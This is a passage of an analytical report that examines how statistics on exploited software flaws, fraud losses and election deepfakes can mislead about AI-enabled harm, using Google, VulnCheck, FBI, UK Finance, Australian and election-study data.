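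The median could also have shortened without attackers working faster. When the number of published flaws grows quickly, a larger share of all flaws are new, which lowers the typical age at exploitation. For example, suppose attackers exploit 40 recent flaws and 60 old ones in each half-year. If the supply of recent flaws grows by 45% and attackers exploit the same share of them, they will exploit 58 recent flaws and 60 old ones. Recent flaws rise from 40% to 49% of those exploited, even though attackers are no faster.

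Google's data provide better evidence of a change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) separates zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is available, from n-days, which they exploit afterwards. According to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), the number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose only from eight to 11. This implies n-days rose from about two or three a month to seven. Zero-days then jumped to 22 in August, so their slower growth may not last.

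Google suggested in September that AI might be helping attackers to exploit patched flaws. In its November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google said it had for the first time found attackers using AI to produce such exploits without human involvement, as Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. This shows that criminals have the capability, but not how much of the year's increase came from AI.

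Mandiant, an incident response company that Google owns, puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, which means that attackers first exploited flaws an average of a week before the patch. The mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus ten. VulnCheck, whose median is 80 days, also counts from a flaw's publication in the catalogue instead of from the patch, and it includes flaws that attackers first used years later. The two figures are therefore compatible, and neither is a good estimate of how long an owner can safely wait to patch.

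The main effect of faster exploitation is that attackers reach more unpatched computers, but a KEV list does not count those computers. Suppose 100,000 computers have a flaw, and every ten days their owners patch half of those still unpatched. An attack that begins on day 20 can reach 25,000 computers and one that begins on day one can reach about 93,000, but the list gains one entry in either case.

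### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, taken from a list at Berkeley and Garrity's own list of Anthropic's discoveries. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same as the overall ratio of 1.4%. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but added that the risk was not imaginary. Infosecurity Magazine reported the finding under the headline *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, although it noted in the first sentence that attackers exploited flaws found without AI at a similar rate.

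The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 1.3% is the share of a particular set of flaws that attackers have exploited so far. The 1.4% is the number of all newly exploited flaws, including many old ones, divided by the number of newly published flaws. Only 347 of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for a year or less, so attackers had exploited at most about 1% of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in that half-year. By this measure, attackers exploited AI-found flaws slightly more often than others, but some of the AI-found flaws may have been public for longer. With only 14 cases, the margin of error runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, which is too wide to show whether AI-found flaws are more or less attractive to attackers.

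A bigger problem is that defenders found these flaws. Defenders typically report a flaw privately and give the maker time to patch it before publication, so a patch is already available when attackers learn of it. Low exploitation may mean that this process works. It is weak evidence of what would happen if attackers found the same flaws first, because a criminal who finds a flaw with AI does not submit it to a list of AI discoveries.

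In at least one confirmed case, criminals used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, according to a Google finding that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May 2026. They planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered, and Google alerted the tool's maker, which issued a patch. If the criminals had been more careful, they could have carried out a large attack using a flaw that was not on any list of AI discoveries.

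Garrity's data do count against the fear that a surge in published flaws would quickly bring an equal surge in attacks. Many owners are slow to install patches, so a published flaw remains useful to attackers for some time, yet attackers ignored about 99% of the AI-found flaws. They may already have had more flaws than they could use. If so, AI would help them more by making flaws easier to exploit than by finding more of them, which fits Google's evidence that most of the growth came from patched flaws.

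When attackers do choose an AI-found flaw, they can exploit it quickly. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Greig reports that one group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week.

AI-found flaws also tend to be more serious. Google found that 50% of those it identified could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 58% of them as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% for the rest. That leaves about 3% of each group for higher ratings, so the groups differ mainly in their shares of low- and medium-risk flaws. Google attributes much of the difference in seriousness to researchers using AI to examine important systems. It also believes public data undercount AI's discoveries, in which case the 1,061 flaws may not be typical of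 those AI finds.

### Project Glasswing's unpublished findings

The most detailed public record of AI-assisted discovery comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The project gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to look for flaws in open-source programs, and reports them to the maintainers.

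In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. By the time of Garrity's mid-year report, 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had exploited one. These numbers mostly measure how quickly people can check and fix flaws, although Garrity saw them as a sign of hype. A finding that nobody has verified or reported cannot have a CVE, and without one it cannot be counted as an exploited AI discovery.

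VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) brings the record up to November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's and found that VulnCheck had used a narrower count of fixes. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed, while Anthropic counted 629 for which maintainers had released a patch, whether or not they had replied to its report. Together the two sources give this picture:

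| Stage in early November 2026 | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Patch available | 629 | 1.7% |
| CVE published | 442 | 1.2% |
| Known exploitation | 2 | 0.005% |

The last percentage is nearly meaningless as an estimate of danger, because attackers had no public information about most of the findings. Among those with a CVE, 0.45% were exploited, compared with 1.3% of AI-found flaws generally, but two cases are too few to conclude much.

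Nobody knows how many of the 31,590 unreviewed findings are real. Reviewers judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and the reviewed findings may not be typical of the rest. VulnCheck cites a less encouraging sample of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick quotes another comparison, in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

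Even if many findings are wrong or trivial, the rest could be dangerous if attackers discover the same flaws. Other people have already found some of them. VulnCheck reports that the number of these duplicates rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates its record in infrequent batches, so most of them may have arisen earlier, but the total still shows that independent rediscovery is fairly common.

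Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic discloses it and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days for both. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the new limits take effect in 2027 and that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find a flaw that has no patch, but more flaws may become public before makers have fixed them.

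A rough calculation suggests why the backlog matters. If half of the unreviewed findings are genuine, and attackers independently find and use 1% of those in a year, they would exploit about 160 flaws that had no patch. By comparison, VulnCheck's list gained 256 flaws in 2025 that attackers had exploited by publication day. Both percentages are guesses, and if attackers found and used only 0.1%, the number would be 16. The estimate depends mainly on how often attackers find the same flaws, which cannot be learned from the exploitation record.

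Human effort limits progress on the backlog. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes its capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. KIberblick adds that nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports went to maintainers who had asked for them, which shifts the checking to people who may already have too much to do. However, the public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so the project's benefit to defenders is larger than 629 patches by an unknown amount.

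### Hurried patches and old devices

Software makers and owners are now trying to patch so quickly that the speed itself creates risks. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. CISA now recommends patching the most urgent flaws within three days. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, and press reports linked them to hurried patching. That link is plausible but uncertain, since large organisations also have outages for other reasons.

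The low share of exploited flaws can help a company decide which patches to rush. If it rushes out 1,000 patches and one in 200 breaks something important, it suffers five outages to protect itself against about 14 flaws that attackers will use somewhere, and perhaps not against that company. It would do better to rush the patches for flaws that attackers are already exploiting or could easily exploit, and to test the rest first. A count of attacks would not include the outages, so a company could report fewer break-ins while its total losses from software flaws increased.

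The surge in AI-prompted patches may be easing for some software. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in early November that it had peaked. Discoveries of new flaws may fall because AI has found most of the easy ones in a program and maintainers have fixed them, which makes the program safer. But discoveries would also fall if maintainers stopped accepting reports or reviewers ran out of time.

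Old devices are a different problem, because their makers eventually stop issuing patches. Many, such as routers and firewalls, sit at the edge of a network, where anyone on the internet can try to attack them. In the first half of 2026, attackers were first seen exploiting 55 flaws that had been public for more than four years. In the same period, CISA issued a directive to US federal agencies on edge devices that no longer receive support.

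Removing such devices reduces harm, but it can also hide a growing hazard. In a hypothetical example, a country has 40,000 old routers and 60,000 new ones. Attackers break into 10% of the old routers and 1% of the new ones each year, for a total of 4,600 break-ins. Owners then replace 30,000 of the old routers with new ones, while better attack tools raise the break-in rates by half, to 15% and 1.5%. The 10,000 remaining old routers now account for 1,500 break-ins and the 90,000 new ones for 1,350. The total falls by 38%, to 2,850, although both kinds of router have become easier to attack.

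As with the patched software, the fall in harm is real, but owners who kept their old routers are worse off. The annual risk of a break-in is now 15% for an old router and 1.5% for a new one. Recording break-ins separately for each kind of router would have shown this. A list of exploited flaws would not help, because a flaw stays on the list after the last vulnerable device is gone.

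## Fraud complaints, bank losses and victim surveys

Unlike lists of exploited software flaws, fraud records count victims and the money they lost. Police and regulators collect complaints, banks add up their customers' losses, and survey researchers ask a sample of the public whether they have been defrauded. Each method misses different people, so a fall in all three is much better evidence than a fall in one that fraud has declined.

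Complaints come only from people who realise they have been cheated, know where to report it and think it worth the effort. Many victims are too ashamed to complain. Banks hear from more victims because customers have to ask for a refund, but they may know nothing about payments in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which combines figures from British banks and card companies, counts cards and accounts instead of people, so one person with two stolen cards counts as two cases. Its case totals exclude failed attempts.

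Surveys can reach victims who told nobody, but they miss anyone who still believes that a fake investment is real. They also measure large losses badly. If one adult in 20,000 lost $1 million to fraud in a year, a survey of 50,000 adults would typically include two or three of them, and the national estimate of losses would vary widely depending on whether the sample included one or four. Surveys of individuals also leave out most fraud against companies.

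### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints overall. Losses from these complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. This is the first edition to track AI, so the figures don't show a trend.

A complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the label can include fraud that didn't use AI and miss fraud that did. Someone who put money into a fake AI trading program may mention AI even if the criminals never used it, and someone who mistook a cloned voice for a real one has no reason to mention it.

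| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type's complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of that type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
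| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for a very low share. Language models are well suited to writing such emails, but victims can seldom tell whether one was used. The ransomware figure is even harder to reconcile with other sources, since only 0.4% of ransomware complaints mention AI, whereas 84% of the ransomware victims in the Semperis survey said attackers had used it.

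Many victims of investment fraud probably do not realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI says the gap between $632 million and the total of more than $8 billion for investment fraud demonstrates this, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters were not using AI. To find out how many are, investigators would have to check a random sample of complaints for signs of AI, whether or not the victim had mentioned it.

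Better deepfakes could reduce the number of complaints labelled as AI-related. The FBI describes fake video interviews in which the speaker's lips do not match the words, or a cough comes at the wrong moment. Victims often recognise AI by such flaws, which become rarer as the software improves. Suppose deepfake videos lure 10,000 people into fake investments, 14% of them complain, and 30% of those who complain mention AI, producing 420 labelled complaints. The next year, better videos lure 20,000 people and 14% complain again, but only 10% of those mention AI. The labelled count drops by a third, to 280, although the number of victims has doubled. It would have fallen as long as fewer than 15% of those who complained mentioned AI.

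In this example, total complaints about investment fraud would still rise by 1,400. Totals for the kinds of fraud in which AI is most useful are therefore a better warning than counts of complaints labelled as involving AI. But these totals can rise late if more convincing fakes make victims slower to realise what has happened.

After enough news stories about deepfakes, people may also start to blame AI for any fraud that fooled them, whether or not it was involved. A rise in next year's figure would therefore be hard to interpret, just as a fall would be.

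### From $20.9 billion to $148 billion

Since many victims never complain, advocacy groups try to estimate the full cost. The July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts American losses to online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion. This is the FBI's $20.877 billion multiplied by 7.1, a multiplier based on a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in which about 14% of financial fraud victims said they had told the police (1/0.14 ≈ 7.1).

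The result depends almost entirely on that percentage. In its original March edition, the Consumer Federation of America lists several others, which would give very different totals for 2025:

| Survey | Share of victims who reported | To whom | Implied losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission research | 2.6% | Government agencies | $803 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | About 10% | Law enforcement | $209 billion |
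| Bureau of Justice Statistics | 14% | Police | $149 billion |
| Pew Research Center | 26% | Law enforcement | $80 billion |

The Consumer Federation of America calls its estimate a floor, but using Pew's figure would nearly halve it. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reports that 1.25% of adults had been victims in the previous year. In a sample of 51,200, that is roughly 640 people, of whom about 90 told the police. With so few cases, the true share of victims who tell the police could easily be anywhere from 11% to 17%, which would put losses between about $125 billion and $185 billion even if every other assumption were right.

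The weakest assumption is that the share of losses reported equals the share of incidents reported. Suppose that out of 100 victims, 10 lose $100,000 each and 90 lose $500 each, and that half of the first group report the crime but only a tenth of the second. Then 14 of the 100 victims report, as in the survey, but their losses make up 48% of the money lost. The right multiplier would be 2.1, and the FBI's total would imply losses of about $43 billion. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people with larger losses may be more likely to report, and uses 14% because there is no reliable national figure for the share of dollars reported.

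In a rough check, multiplying the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 does not reproduce the total from the 2017 survey that supplied the multiplier. The survey put total losses for the year at just over $3.2 billion. Victims reported losses of about $1 billion to the FBI in 2015 and $4.2 billion in 2020, so the 2017 figure was probably in between. Even $1 billion multiplied by 7.1 is more than twice the survey's total. Part of the difference could be because the FBI also counts losses by businesses and the survey may have missed some very large losses.

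The Consumer Federation of America supports its estimate with a survey by IPX1031, a property-exchange company, in which 30% of adults said they had been scam victims in the past year, with an average loss of $1,600. That implies total losses of about $128 billion, close to the federation's estimate. But 30% is 24 times the share that Morgan reports. Fraud has grown since 2017, but hardly 24-fold, so the two surveys must use very different definitions of a victim, and the similar totals are probably a coincidence.

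*Targeting scams* (2026), a report by the Australian government's National Anti-Scam Centre, cites an official survey in which 71% of people who experienced a scam had notified an authority or heard from one. It warns against adding 30% to reported losses to account for the rest, because many people who didn't report probably lost little or nothing. Reporting rates also depend heavily on the question asked, as the contrast between 71% and 14% shows. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's American survey, 82% of victims said they had told a payment provider, but only about a tenth had told law enforcement.

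Multiplying reported losses by a fixed number to estimate total losses adds no information about the trend. The estimate rose by 25.8% in 2025 because reported losses did. If the share of losses that victims report had risen from 14% to 17.6%, the estimate would have increased by the same amount without any growth in fraud.

The federation also multiplied the AI figure by 7.1, which gives $6.3 billion. This adjusts for victims who did not complain, but not for those who complained without noticing that AI was used. The press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", although that sum is already part of the $148.2 billion.

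### Chip cards and online card fraud

Banks count a loss however the criminal caused it, so their records can include AI-enabled fraud even when the victim didn't notice the AI. The records also cover enough years to test what happened after a defence spread. Criminals can make a working duplicate of a payment card by copying its magnetic stripe, but a chip is much harder to copy. UK Finance attributes the decline in counterfeit-card fraud since 2008 to the introduction of chips in Britain and their later adoption abroad.

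| British-issued cards | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit-card losses | £36.9 million | £16.3 million | £4.7 million | £4.7 million |
| Online, phone and mail-order losses | £432.3 million | £506.4 million | £360.5 million | £423.5 million |
| Online, phone and mail-order cases | 1.44 million | 2.05 million | 2.13 million | 3.20 million |
| Average loss per online, phone or mail-order case | £301 | £247 | £169 | £132 |

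Losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% between 2016 and 2025. The fall looks real, since less reporting is unlikely to explain it. Customers had the same reason as before to ask for their money back, and they reported far more card fraud of other kinds.

The usual account, that chip cards drove criminals online, is harder to judge because this series begins eight years after counterfeit fraud started to fall and misses the period when most of them would have switched. From 2016 to 2018, online, phone and mail-order losses rose by £74 million while counterfeit losses fell by only £21 million, so most of the rise probably had other causes. Both kinds of loss fell over the next five years.

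Whether card fraud as a whole became less of a danger depends on the measure. Between 2016 and 2025, total card losses fell by 4%, before adjusting for inflation, and losses per pound spent fell by 32% because people were using their cards much more. But customers had to deal with twice as many cases, 3.8 million in 2025, although banks refunded nearly all of them.

A later defence reduced losses for a shorter time. Banks introduced stronger login and payment checks, often with a passcode sent to the customer's phone. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* credits these checks with that year's declines in card and remote banking fraud. But as online, phone and mail-order losses fell by £35 million, losses from card identity theft, in which criminals open or take over an account in someone else's name, rose by £27 million. Up to three-quarters of the reduction may therefore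 have been fraud that moved to card identity theft. By 2025, card identity theft losses had fallen by £25 million, but online, phone and mail-order losses had risen by £63 million, partly because criminals had learned to talk people into giving away their passcodes.

### Attempted, blocked and completed fraud

UK Finance also publishes the value of unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder did not approve) that banks stop. Adding this to losses from completed fraud gives the value of attempted fraud, which helps show whether losses fell because criminals tried less or because banks blocked more.

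| Unauthorised fraud | Attempted in 2024 | Attempted in 2025 | Blocked in 2024 | Blocked in 2025 | Change in losses | Change in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,783 million | £1,928 million | 67% | 69% | 0% | +11% |
| Remote banking | £409 million | £345 million | 65% | 70% | −27% | +11% |
| Cheques | £62 million | £112 million | 87% | 96% | −49% | −28% |
| All | £2,254 million | £2,384 million | 67% | 70% | −5% | +11% |

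Cheque fraud is the clearest case of harm falling while attacks increase. Criminals attempted 80% more cheque fraud by value, yet losses halved because banks stopped nearly all of it. Customers were better protected but depended more on the banks' checks. If banks had blocked the same share as in 2024, losses would have been about £14.6 million instead of £4.1 million.

Attempted fraud in remote banking (internet, telephone and mobile) fell by 16%, and banks blocked a larger share of it. The two changes contributed about equally to the 27% fall in losses. Cases rose by 11%, so more customers lost money, but they lost less on average.

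The value of blocked fraud is less certain than the value of losses, because a bank that stops the same criminal three times may record three attempts, and better detection can reveal attempts that previously went unnoticed. The fall in remote banking losses is more certain. They have nearly halved since 2021, from £199.5 million to £104.4 million. Customers' move from websites to banking apps explains only a little of this, because mobile banking losses rose by £18 million while internet banking losses fell by £106 million. However, card losses rose by £70 million over the same four years, about three-quarters of the fall in remote banking losses. The totals can't show whether the same criminals switched from remote banking to card fraud.

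These blocking figures leave out authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Losses from this fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Losses fell by about £21 million for scams in which a criminal poses as a bank, a manager or a supplier to divert a payment. The sender's bank can sometimes catch these scams by checking that the name matches the account. A name check is little help when the victim means to pay the fraudster, as with a fake shop, investment or romance. Losses from these scams rose by about £113 million, more than five times the fall in the first group, so displacement from one group to the other probably accounts for only part of the growth.

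Scam attempts may have grown faster than completed fraud. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, reports a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions. Banks recorded only 7% more cases of push payment fraud. If both figures applied to the same customers, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third (1.07/1.62 = 0.66). But some of the rise in attempts may reflect better detection by BioCatch.

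First estimates can be badly wrong. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported that push payment fraud cases fell by 20% in 2024, which UK Finance attributed to better detection technology and growing consumer awareness. UK Finance's latest tables show a fall of only 0.4%, from 232,427 to 231,474, which leaves little improvement for those factors to explain. Similarly, PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* reported 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025, but the full-year count rose by 7%.

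The evidence of a fall is better for one part of this fraud. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of push payment fraud, which gives them more reason to prevent it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) summarises an independent evaluation published by the Payment Systems Regulator. The evaluation found that losses over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect.

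UK Finance's 19% rise may be consistent with the 21% fall over Faster Payments, because its total also includes international transfers and other payment systems. UK Finance also dates a fraud from when a bank confirms it, so the 2025 figure includes investment scams that began before the rule. Some criminals may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Less reporting is unlikely to have caused the 21% fall, since a better chance of a refund gives victims more reason to come forward. The fall over Faster Payments is therefore probably real, but push payment fraud still grew overall.

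### Australia's fall and partial rebound

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023. It combines reports from five sources, including banks and a cybercrime hotline run for the police, and tries to remove duplicates.

| Year | Reported scam losses (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.8 billion |
| 2022 | $3.1 billion |
| 2023 | $2.7 billion |
| 2024 | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion |

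Scam losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, then rose by 7.8% in 2025. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud as annual scam losses exceed $2 billion* highlights that losses remain 29.7% below their 2022 peak, while *Wrong direction*, by the consumer advocacy group Consumer Action, highlights the latest rise. Both are correct, but losses in 2025 were also about a fifth higher than in 2021, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on measuring from 2022, the worst year.

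The number of scam reports is a poor guide to actual harm. Reports fell by 17.8% in 2024, according to AFIA's *NASC*, a summary from a finance industry association, and by another 2.7% in 2025. But reports involving a loss rose by 11.2% in 2025. The National Anti-Scam Centre suggests that call and text blocking may mean fewer people encounter scams, and that people may be tired of reporting them or may be going directly to businesses. It also suggests that AI may be making scams harder to recognise. Reports could therefore fall whether people encounter fewer scams or fail to recognise more of them.

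Reports of text scams to Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service, fell by 62% in 2025, but losses from these scams rose from A$14 million to A$18 million. Phone companies blocked more than 153 million scam texts that year, so people probably received fewer, but some of those that got through caused very large losses.

Some scammers may also have switched from phone calls to online scams. Scamwatch losses from phone calls fell by A$35 million in 2025, while losses from scams on websites, apps and social media rose by A$28 million. Blocking calls does not stop fraudulent advertisements on social media. However, online scams might have grown anyway, and nobody has tracked individual scammers from one method to the other.

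Changes in the data make the 2025 rise hard to interpret. The bank data exchange, which supplied the largest share of the losses, stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so analysts can't tell whether its total rose because customers lost more or because more banks joined. Losses in the five largest scam categories fell by a combined A$133 million, but losses in the "other" category rose by A$290 million. Some of the apparent 11% fall in investment scam losses could therefore be due to a change in classification.

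The best independent check is the Australian Bureau of Statistics survey, which does not depend on victims coming forward. It estimates that 596,600 people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. This is evidence of a real fall in the number of victims, mostly of phishing, but it is weak evidence about the largest losses. The fall in money lost between 2022 and 2024 also looks at least partly real, because it was large and coincided with more blocking by banks and phone companies. But it began in a year when the centre was open for only six months, so the centre can't have caused all of it.

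## Disinformation counts and tests of persuasion

Someone who loses money to fraud can usually say how much. Someone who votes differently because of a fake video may never learn that it was fake, and no bank keeps a record of the change. People who study disinformation, meaning falsehoods that somebody spreads in order to deceive, therefore mostly count things that happen earlier. Public debate often treats five quantities as one:

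| Quantity | Usual evidence | Why a low figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False items produced | Lists of known cases, automated detectors | Nobody noticed the rest |
| Items detected or removed | Fact-checks, takedown totals | Fewer people were looking |
| People who saw them | View counts, browsing records | A small group may have seen a great many |
| People who believed them | Surveys, experiments | Researchers can ask about only a few claims |
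| Effects on conduct or votes | Field experiments | Small effects are hard to detect |

The production of disinformation and people's exposure to it can change separately. A campaign could make ten times as many fake images without increasing total exposure if each image reached a tenth as many people.

### What people counted in 2024

The best-known count of election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's list of AI uses during the 2024 elections worldwide, and report that half involved no intention to deceive. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Four of the other 39 cases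 were financial scams, which leaves 35 examples of political deception. They estimate that the maker of every deceptive case could have produced something similar without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

Like the AI Incident Database, WIRED's list is limited to cases that somebody noticed and thought worth recording. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may be missing many cases, but point out that a separate list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. If both lists relied on news coverage, they could easily have missed the same cases.

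Clegg (2024), in Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation" during that year's major elections. As worded, the denominator includes false claims on every subject. If a fifth of the fact-checked items had been political, AI's share of political misinformation could have been close to 5%. The figure also counts fact-checkers' ratings, so it doesn't measure how many people saw each item.

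AI's share was much larger in another count. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the News Literacy Project found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. AI made up about one in eight items in those two groups. This is compatible with Meta's lower figure because Meta's total also includes plain false statements, which need no fake image.

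The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only items that had spread widely. Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that the institute's researchers confirmed 16 viral cases during Britain's 2024 general election. TechInformed summarises an earlier report in which they found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. According to DIGIT, they found viral examples in the American election, including bot farms that imitated voters, but no evidence of a measurable effect on the result.

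The Alan Turing Institute attributes the lack of impact partly to the small amount of misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers. It adds that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment on voters. Opinion polls commonly have a margin of error of about three points, so they would not detect the effect of a deepfake that moved the vote by half a point.

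These counts were low, but they don't show a decline, because nobody had counted the same things in the same way before. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that there was too little data to support either the early predictions of a flood of deepfakes or the later claim that 2024 was the "AI election that wasn't".

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

A detector that scans every image finds far more than a list of notable cases. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the vote. It flagged 5.9% of them, or about 11,000 posts, whereas WIRED listed 78 cases for a whole year of elections. Many of the flagged images would not have qualified for WIRED's list because they were jokes, illustrations or pictures with an edited logo.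 Livernoche and colleagues describe most of the flagged images as benign or non-political, but the share in their own figures is 49.4%.

In tests on real posts, the detector caught 78% of known fakes and wrongly flagged about 0.8% of genuine images. Correcting the flagged share of 5.9% for both errors gives a true share of about 6.6%, since (5.9 − 0.8)/(77.9 − 0.8) = 0.066. On Bluesky, where the detector flagged 2.2% of images, the same rate of false flags would mean that more than a third of the flagged images were genuine. That correction is rough because the 0.8% comes from about eight mistakes, but it shows that a detector can overcount fakes where they are rare even if it undercounts them overall.

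The fakes drew few views. Flagged images made up 7.9% of the posts from X but only 0.5% of the views, so the average flagged post got about one-seventeenth as many views as the average unflagged post. Politically harmful deepfakes drew 0.1% of views. Most of the accounts that posted many deepfakes had small followings, which may explain the low views better than readers' wariness does. Realistic fabricated images, which could pass for news photographs, were rarer but drew more views than most other political fakes.

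*Synthetic politics*, an earlier study, found that about 12% of images in X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. The Canadian figure for X about six months later was 7.9%, about a third lower. The difference is not evidence that people were making fewer fakes, because the researchers used different detectors in the two countries, and the Canadian team excluded reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

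In the United States, production of AI political content seems to have grown. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, examined websites, emails and X posts for 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. They also cite a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that advertisers had spent nearly $80 million on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 election cycle. This is evidence of wider use, much of which may be harmless. For example, a campaign that uses a chatbot to draft its page on road repairs adds to the total without deceiving anyone.

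*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants sometimes made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. A ban on deceptive deepfakes could therefore reduce deception without reducing the amount of AI content, and counts from a detector that flags all AI content would not show the improvement.

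Election counts also leave out other dangerous moments. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, describes a Turing Institute warning that people increasingly use AI to spread falsehoods and incite violence after terrorist attacks and similar events. A low count during an election campaign is weak evidence of what would happen in the hours after a bombing, when people want news and reliable facts are scarce.

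### Who sees false content

Even an accurate figure for average exposure can mislead, because a few people see most of the false content. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reviews the evidence, including a study of Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US campaign. In that study, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures and 10% for 98%.

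Suppose 1,000 users with this pattern see 1,000 false posts in total, an average of one each. The ten most exposed users see 70 posts each, the next 90 see about three each, and the remaining 900 share 20 posts, so nearly all of them see none. If the top ten then see 10% more and everyone else sees 60% less, the total falls from 1,000 to 890. The average falls by 11%, even though the top ten, who are the most likely to act on what they see, now see 77 posts each.

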